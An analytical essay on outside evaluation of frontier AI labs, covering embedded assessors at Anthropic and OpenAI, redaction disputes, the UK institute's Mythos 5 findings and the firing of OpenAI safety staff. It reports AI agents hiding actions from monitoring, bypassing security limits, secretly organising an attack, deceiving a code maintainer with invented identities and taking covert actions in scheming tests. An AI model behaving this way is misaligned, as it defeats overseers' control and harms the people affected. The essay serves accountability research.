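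Some evidence suggests that evaluators find faults when they work inside a company. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported a similar result at OpenAI in October, after one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. These exercises had a narrow target and a clear measure of success, which probably made them easier than judging a whole company.

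### METR's November assessment

METR's most ambitious work inside a developer so far is its study, published on 5 November, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. McCandlish says the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The study still gives a good idea of what outsiders can learn with deep access, and of what they may be unable to pass on.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They received data on training and computing power and test scores for unreleased models, and they interviewed staff. They measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model, and compared its growth rate since October 2025 with its earlier rate.

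It had been growing 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. Most of AI's help came from assisting human researchers. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

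Employees reported a much bigger effect. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had been similarly sceptical in May about Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, but this time it had internal measurements to use instead.

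Nobody could have reached this result from outside, because the public hasn't seen the newest models in the analysis. Those models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have argued that the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) He adds that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. If so, the inside data changed the assessors' minds, which suggests they weren't just confirming what they already believed.

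METR also listed reasons why its estimate might be wrong. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it wasn't confident in that conclusion.

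Whether there is a bottleneck matters a lot for what happens next. But Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information from this study, removed the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and that METR's team had some disagreements.

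Readers can test part of METR's conclusion without seeing the hidden evidence by checking whether Anthropic's public models improve as fast as METR's estimate implies. This check takes months, and readers can learn little from it about the bottlenecks until one appears.

An embarrassing finding is convincing evidence of openness only if publishing it harms the company, and this study may have done Anthropic little harm. It did make the company look bad, because Amodei had asked everyone to slow down and two months later an outsider reported that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed. But Anthropic was about to go public, and some investors would see faster progress as good news.

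The embedded programme should give a better test, because its terms allow only narrow redactions. It isn't clear whether the permitted categories of redaction would cover an account of what drives the speedup. The October terms made a difference if METR's next report can include that kind of evidence, but if Anthropic removes it again under a different heading, the terms mostly gave METR a right to complain.

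### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) set out most of the terms.

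| Assessor | Scope | Length and stages | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, for agreed models, periods and questions; staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
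| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests may have missed; whether its monitors notice misbehaviour | Two assessments, the second still under discussion in November | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI says reports will follow |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are good enough | A second stage in 2027, on how the results affect release decisions | Models, safety documents and researchers approved in advance by OpenAI | OpenAI says reports will follow |
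| Goodfire | Watching training runs, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and improving alignment | Continuing work alongside OpenAI's researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published along the way |

METR's first assessment focuses on one reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by trial, error and reward. METR can decide what to look for in that run and how. If it suspects that the model learned to hide something halfway through training, for example, it can compare copies saved before and after that point. OpenAI says in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

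Apollo's work is closer to an audit because it starts from claims that may be false. Apollo will check whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers' controls, whether tough tests can provoke them into trying, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt.

An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars it from publishing what an OpenAI employee says unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week in August. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

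This rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, and a company would probably be more careful about a formal statement than about a casual answer. But it weakens staff interviews when they are most useful, which is when an employee knows something the records don't show.

Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the role looks a lot like contract work, which ISO would probably count as first-party testing. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, since its specialists can look for problems while a model is still training. But its work gives outsiders weaker evidence about whether the company's claims are true.

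METR's October proposal also asked developers to help outsiders measure how much AI is speeding up their research, but none of the four agreements covers this. As a result, readers have METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but no comparable outside estimate for OpenAI.

### Is this employee-like access?

Critics quickly pointed out that employees don't need the company's approval every time they ask a question, talk to a colleague or read a document. Apollo has to send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI, which can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams. The magazine discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, but its criticism is based on terms that the assessors and OpenAI published. The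 criticism is also consistent with METR's own view in October that outside researchers would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

The most serious limit is probably that OpenAI chooses which staff an outsider meets. An outsider most needs to meet employees who think the safety documents are wrong, but OpenAI has the least reason to include them. METR had a similar worry when it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report. Anthropic's October terms go much further by encouraging ordinary staff to approach METR.

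OpenAI argues that access should depend on the work, because some investigations need long periods on site with sensitive systems while others can rely on released models or public documents. It says the assessors get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible, and that this lets them find failures OpenAI hadn't anticipated. It describes the agreements as a first phase, with longer embedded work to come, and says they support its commitments under the White House accord.

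OpenAI's argument has some merit. Four groups with different skills may find more than one group with wider access, and an assessor studying one training run has little need for access to the rest of the company. Limiting information also prevents leaks. But while assessors might need different materials, that isn't a reason for the company to choose which employees they meet, because an assessor can't know in advance who has the relevant information.

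How OpenAI compares with Anthropic also depends on the evaluator. Apollo's terms at OpenAI seem better than SecureBio's at Anthropic, because Apollo can publish conclusions without approval. Apollo's terms are close to those of Anthropic's middle tier, but with tighter limits on subject and staff. The two companies differ most in their terms for METR, which has access to much of Anthropic but to only one training run at OpenAI.

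Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the agreements because nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them. He also thinks they don't meet Altman's pledge, and hopes OpenAI will treat them as a step towards it. ITPro, however, says political pressure forced OpenAI to make the agreements. Both could be right if no law required the agreements but OpenAI expected worse treatment without them.

### How far the bank examiner comparison goes

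Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is useful because someone who works at a company all year hears about things nobody thought worth reporting, as well as what the company would prepare for a visitor.

Several OpenAI researchers told investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An evaluator working in the building that spring could have heard about this two months before the agents used such a board to organise an attack, though OpenAI might not have acted on a warning.

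In the United States, federal bank examiners have a legal right to look into all of a bank's affairs, including its customers' accounts, and obstructing them can be a crime. If they find something dangerous, their agency can order the bank to change it. METR, by contrast, has access to Anthropic under an agreement that excludes customer data, and it can't order the company to change anything. If METR concluded that an internal model was too dangerous to keep running, it could tell Anthropic and later the public.

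A regulator also chooses its own examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose the groups that evaluated them. Both companies picked groups with good reputations, and Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's four "good picks". But nothing in the arrangement would stop a company from picking more lenient evaluators.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that Anthropic's arrangement compares poorly with bank supervision, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects Anthropic's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access gives them. In the same article, John Strand of the security firm Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the best news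 of the week and hopes it becomes standard.

Krell's point is fair. The three people on the inquiry at OpenAI had only one incident to study, and they still had to hand most of the reading to unreliable AI agents. But having more people isn't enough by itself. JPMorgan Chase had resident examiners in 2012 when it lost about $6 billion on trades made from its London office. A small team can also do well if it picks a narrow question, as in the three-week attacks on monitoring systems. Six people probably can't certify that Anthropic is safe, but they may be able to show that a particular claim is false.

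METR shares more of its findings with the public than bank examiners, who keep most of theirs confidential. Bank customers can accept that secrecy because examiners report to an agency that can force the bank to act, and because the government insures most people's deposits. METR has no such backing. Its influence depends almost entirely on what it can publish, so redacting its findings does more harm than keeping a bank examiner's findings confidential.

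## What can a company do about a tester or finding it dislikes?

A company that voluntarily gives testers access has at least seven ways to influence what the public learns from them. Each has legitimate uses, so a company that uses one isn't necessarily hiding something.

| What the company can do | A documented case | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tester | OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who will work at its offices | Transluce published the rule |
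| Narrow the scope | OpenAI limited the Hugging Face inquiry to seven agreed questions | The investigators listed the limits |
| Delay | OpenAI supplied the fullest set of transcripts only on the investigators' third visit, though nobody has shown that it did so deliberately | The investigators described the sequence |
| Redact | OpenAI could redact the public summary of a test of its monitoring | The summary, but not what OpenAI had removed |
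| Leave the review | Companies could leave METR's early 2026 pilot unannounced | Nothing, if any company did |
| Withhold the next model | Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute first | Press reports, with no official reason |
| Enforce confidentiality | Some contracts bar testers from publishing confidential information without the company's consent | A journalist's description of one contract |

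### Approving people and access

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for six weeks of work starting in early December 2026. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

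Readers seldom see disputes over a test's scope. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, reports that the scope of METR's Hugging Face inquiry caused friction inside OpenAI. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access.

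It is harder to blame anyone for a delay. OpenAI invited the investigators back after they pointed out gaps in the data, so the gaps look more like the result of a poor first search than of obstruction. But testers given three days before a launch and no return visit would have had to publish findings based on incomplete data.

### Leaving without telling anyone

METR let companies withdraw without any announcement from the pilot behind its Frontier Risk Report. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst problems had left, METR could have described the other four accurately and still made the industry look safer than it was.

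METR says it offered this option because its work relies on good relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. A customer or regulator, though, might well want to know which of the four had the weakest monitoring.

METR left out some unflattering claims because they were weakly supported and not very relevant, as most careful writers would do no matter whom the claims were about. METR stands by its conclusions, but it had to decide which claims were solid while also wanting the companies to invite it back.

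A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true of the pilot. Since then, the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors. They need evaluators more than they did before, but they can still choose which ones to hire.

### The fight over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people with knowledge of the private talks said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one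 person, and a week later Anthropic announced terms under which it can't veto METR's findings.

Reuters doesn't explain the change. Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September, including control of their findings and protection from retaliation, and more than 200 researchers had signed them. The conditions may have contributed to the change, but no source says so.

Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that Anthropic keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

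An earlier OpenAI arrangement was stricter. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August and gave the company a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The testers say they expect more transparency in future evaluations, so OpenAI's practice may since have changed.

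Even so, the summary was embarrassing for OpenAI. It disclosed an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system, and a possible way for agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to bypass security limits and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the testers hadn't verified the fixes.

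A company can also use its contract with the tester. One that Reuters saw lets the developer block publication of confidential information, as technology companies' contracts typically do. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. If she is right, a company rarely has to use its contract to get a milder report.

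### The UK institute and Claude Mythos 5.1

A few weeks after publishing an embarrassing finding about one Anthropic model, the UK AI Security Institute missed the pre-release testing of the next. There is at least as much evidence that pressure from the US government caused this as that the finding did, though the timing looks suspicious.

In July 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and disabled Anthropic's safeguards against hacking. Across the tests, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5, according to eWeek. In one run, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then used invented identities to lobby its maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world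 harm.

The institute published its first account in early August. Anthropic acknowledged the episode that month and said that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It also paused some outside hacking tests.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first Anthropic model the institute hadn't been able to test before release, although similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no reason. The British government said the institute was still working closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the previous week.

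Some British officials thought Washington might have asked Anthropic to withhold its new model from Britain, but nobody had confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times story. The US had temporarily stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to widen access at home and abroad.

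The suspicion became more plausible later that month. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to test in the US first. OpenAI had no grievance over the Mythos 5 finding, so revenge for it would not easily explain a request to both companies. The institute's director also wrote that nobody outside the US had Mythos 5.1.

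This doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations and the institute still got to test it, as eWeek points out. Anthropic may also have wanted better containment before it let anyone run another hacking test, since it had just paused some of these tests. No source says that the institute's publication caused the exclusion.

The institute didn't soften its criticism. On 23 October it published a longer study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), based on simulated replays of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problems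 were most prominent in Mythos 5.

Less than three weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. The institute had tested the underlying model before the release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This suggests that if Anthropic had been punishing the institute, it soon stopped. In December the institute also published hacking results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested without the public version's guardrails.

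Being left out of even one release matters, because a tester who gets the model only after launch has missed the best time to prompt changes to its safeguards. Anthropic has said that it changed its safeguards in the past because of findings from government testers. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute, which had found the original fault, couldn't check that improvement before the model was released.

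### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. One was Korbak, METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. Another, Mikita Balesni, had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

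OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three employees it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, and said the decisions were not about raising safety concerns. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

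Two of the three fired researchers said OpenAI cited their contact with outside evaluators or safety groups. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier.

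According to the Journal, OpenAI was looking for the source of a news story about how Astra works. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, a messaging app, with an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators named that researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the publication that ran the story, and all three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI says Signal wasn't approved, but its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

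OpenAI and two of the researchers seem to agree that messages to an outsider played some part, but they disagree about whether the messages were misconduct or a pretext. The public can't tell who is right, because OpenAI keeps the details private and the researchers say they never received a written explanation.

The effect on other employees could be similar either way. An engineer who has just watched METR's main contact leave with a security guard may decide not to tell an assessor about a gap in a monitoring system. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, though he is not a neutral witness. The three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it "strongly agreed" with their letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, replies that OpenAI would have said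 so whether or not it agreed, and calls clear rules a key early test.

The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, although it covers less than METR had proposed.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Many people who test AI models have no agreement with the developer. They use ordinary customer accounts, and the terms of service generally forbid attempts to get around the safeguards, which is most of what a red-teamer does. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot will give dangerous medical advice late in a long conversation. The company's filters may not distinguish her from a customer who keeps asking for forbidden material. The company could close her account, which would end the experiment. It could also threaten to sue her for breaking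 the terms, and she might drop the work even if the company would have lost in court.

Large organisations can get exceptions that the doctoral student probably couldn't have negotiated. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety, and called this normal industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for evaluation and safety, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*.

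A "safe harbor" would give her the protection in advance. The company promises not to sue people who test in good faith (the legal part) and not to block their accounts for it (the technical part). Many speakers at a 2024 workshop supported protections like these, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections cover security testing, but that the law needs to cover bias, discrimination and harmful outputs explicitly. A researcher who shows that a chatbot leaks passwords may therefore be safer than one who shows that it discriminates against job applicants. Geiger also said that real examples of deterred research would help the case, which suggests that advocates were short of them.

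Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that he had no such procedure for AI flaws and just published papers. He wasn't sure whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many other companies had built products on. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for AI modelled on the software one, with an added process for adjudication. AI probably needs adjudication more than software does, because people will disagree about whether a given answer is a flaw.

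Some protections for outside testers already exist. HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report flaws, says these have reduced participants' legal risk and made AI models safer, though it has an interest in saying so. Anthropic lets organisations apply for Mythos, a version of its public model Fable with looser safeguards. Fable blocks penetration testing and most biology research, so many specialists couldn't do their tests without access to Mythos. But Anthropic decides who qualifies, whereas a safe harbor would also protect people it hadn't approved.

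### Which limits are reasonable?

Companies have legitimate security reasons to restrict testers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists at RUSI, a British defence think tank, lists seven risks of outside access. They include theft of the model, tampering with it, accidental exposure of secrets, and access that continues after the work has ended. Although Google supported the project, the paper's recommendations begin by saying that security concerns shouldn't impede safety-critical evaluation. Its remedies include giving testers only the access their task requires, and only for a limited time.

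Precautions like these don't have to weaken testing. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI had people accompany the testers on site, and the testers' company-issued devices never left the premises. The testers still found serious flaws. Reuters reports that the companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also limit how much testing gets done while so few groups can do the work.

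Protecting trade secrets can justify removing a passage from a report. It's much harder to see how it justifies hiding the removal, since a rival learns almost nothing from a note that OpenAI removed a paragraph about monitoring. Apollo Research can publish this kind of information because its agreement with OpenAI lets it explain the conditions and limitations of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The hard cases are secrets that are themselves the risk, such as a new model design that makes an agent's reasoning unreadable.

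Dangerous details are a good reason to delay publication. Instructions for getting round Codex's limits could have hurt users before OpenAI fixed the flaw, and perhaps afterwards if the fix didn't work. But a tester can usually report that the flaw existed, how serious it was and whether anyone has checked the fix, without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

Tests can also cause harm, as one nearly did in the Mythos 5 incident. A developer can reasonably insist on containment and pause testing until it is in place. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that the UK institute has decided to run its future evaluations without a network connection. Once a tester has fixed the problem, the developer can no longer use it to justify keeping the tester out. However, offline testing would not have shown the institute how Mythos 5 would treat a real stranger.

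One way to judge a limit is to ask whether the company set it before seeing any results and would also apply it to good results. A company that redacts a poor test score as confidential but advertises a good one from the same test is protecting its reputation.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. OpenAI set this rule in advance, and it appears to cover good and bad results alike, but it could still hide important findings. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was also internal. If Transluce finds a similar problem, its full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public version will have to leave it out.

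## Who is competent and independent enough to do the testing?

No kind of tester currently does well on all four of expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. The small research groups with the most relevant skills depend on the companies for access. Government institutes don't need the companies' money, but they answer to politicians. The consultancies that could supply hundreds of staff also sell the models they would be testing.

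### Four criteria

A competent tester has to know how to make a model fail and how to run an investigation, which involves deciding what counts as evidence, doubting what the client says and taking responsibility for a written opinion. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, based on conversations with people who check AI for ordinary businesses, finds that technologists tend to have the technical skills and auditors the investigative ones, and that neither group has learned enough from the other.

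An independent tester has nothing to gain or lose from the result. Payment is the obvious conflict of interest, but a tester may also hope for a job at the company, have friends there, or work for a government that wants the company to succeed. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment.

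Apparent conflicts of interest are an imperfect guide to bias, because a tester who has one can still be honest and a tester without one can be biased in a way nobody has noticed. A company that invites outside testers partly to earn trust needs testers who are independent and also look independent.

Companies decide what access testers get, but a tester can make access easier to grant by protecting confidential information well. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a few named colleagues may see. METR applies them to its funding and its relationships with developers, as well as to its access to unreleased models.

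Freedom to publish is of little use if the tester publishes only a verdict. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. Readers should be able to judge a test's quality and limits, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it where feasible.

Expertise and independence depend mostly on the tester itself, while access and freedom to publish depend on its agreement with each company. METR can therefore be in a stronger position at Anthropic than at OpenAI in the same month.

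### Research groups

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have done most of the publicly documented testing of frontier models for misbehaviour. METR has worked with five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) and has told Anthropic that its evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. Few other testers have published anything as critical of a company's reasoning.

Apollo specialises in testing AI models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint project with Apollo that looked for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The tests found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers then trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of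 covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at noticing tests.

The project is good evidence of Apollo's skill, but it complicates its independence. Apollo is now assessing whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. If OpenAI still relies on anything that came out of the joint work, Apollo will partly be assessing its own work. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point to a similar difficulty, that the line between developing and conducting an evaluation is sometimes blurred.

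These groups have the least control over their access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so an engineer with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to get in touch. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

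### Government institutes

A test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a good example of what a government team can find. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team found two new security flaws but at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits this work with improving its products' security. A team that knew only conventional hacking, or only AI, would probably have missed the combined attack.

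No developer pays the UK AI Security Institute, which has found faults in several companies' models and published an embarrassing account of Claude Mythos 5. It says the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, and it describes a test as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses.

But governments have their own interests. They want AI companies to invest at home, they buy AI for their armies, and they compete with each other. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The group, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, says it has refocused on the science of measurement, partly "to build trust and support confident adoption". Better measurement should help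 safety too, but an institute whose government wants people to adopt AI may find it awkward to publish a result that puts them off. The UK institute's technical skill also made no difference when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the institute testing it.

### Firms that test for a living

Consultancies and accounting firms know how to staff a long investigation and keep records that will hold up in a dispute, but few have much experience with frontier models. The main attempt to combine the two kinds of expertise is Faculty, the AI business that Accenture has put in charge of its evaluations at Anthropic.

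Specialist companies go deeper on narrower questions. Gray Swan ran the prompt-injection attacks on GPT-6 Astra, Vals AI scores models on professional work such as legal and financial tasks, and Goodfire examines models' internal workings. A company that runs the same test on every developer's models is useful to a buyer even if it is paid, because favouring every developer wouldn't change the ranking much. Custom tests are more vulnerable to bias. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which designs tests for businesses, told Fathom that she helps clients define what counts as good in every engagement because no clear standards exist. A sensible client will use that conversation to describe its real risks, but a client could also use it to settle on a test it will pass.

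Goodfire has the closest tie of the three to a developer. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. Mowshowitz leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives. Refusing the money counts in its favour, but an evaluator that might sell itself to a company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

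### Rival developers

Other frontier developers have the most expertise, but also the most obvious conflict of interest. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted and at refusing to reveal their hidden prompts. They did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models*. When the models might get a fact wrong, Claude often refused to answer, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up. Anthropic had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but found o3 and o4-mini roughly comparable to its own models, according to Mezha's Ukrainian report, *OpenAI та Anthropic провели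 взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. Anthropic also found that most of the models it examined, though not o3, flattered users to some degree.

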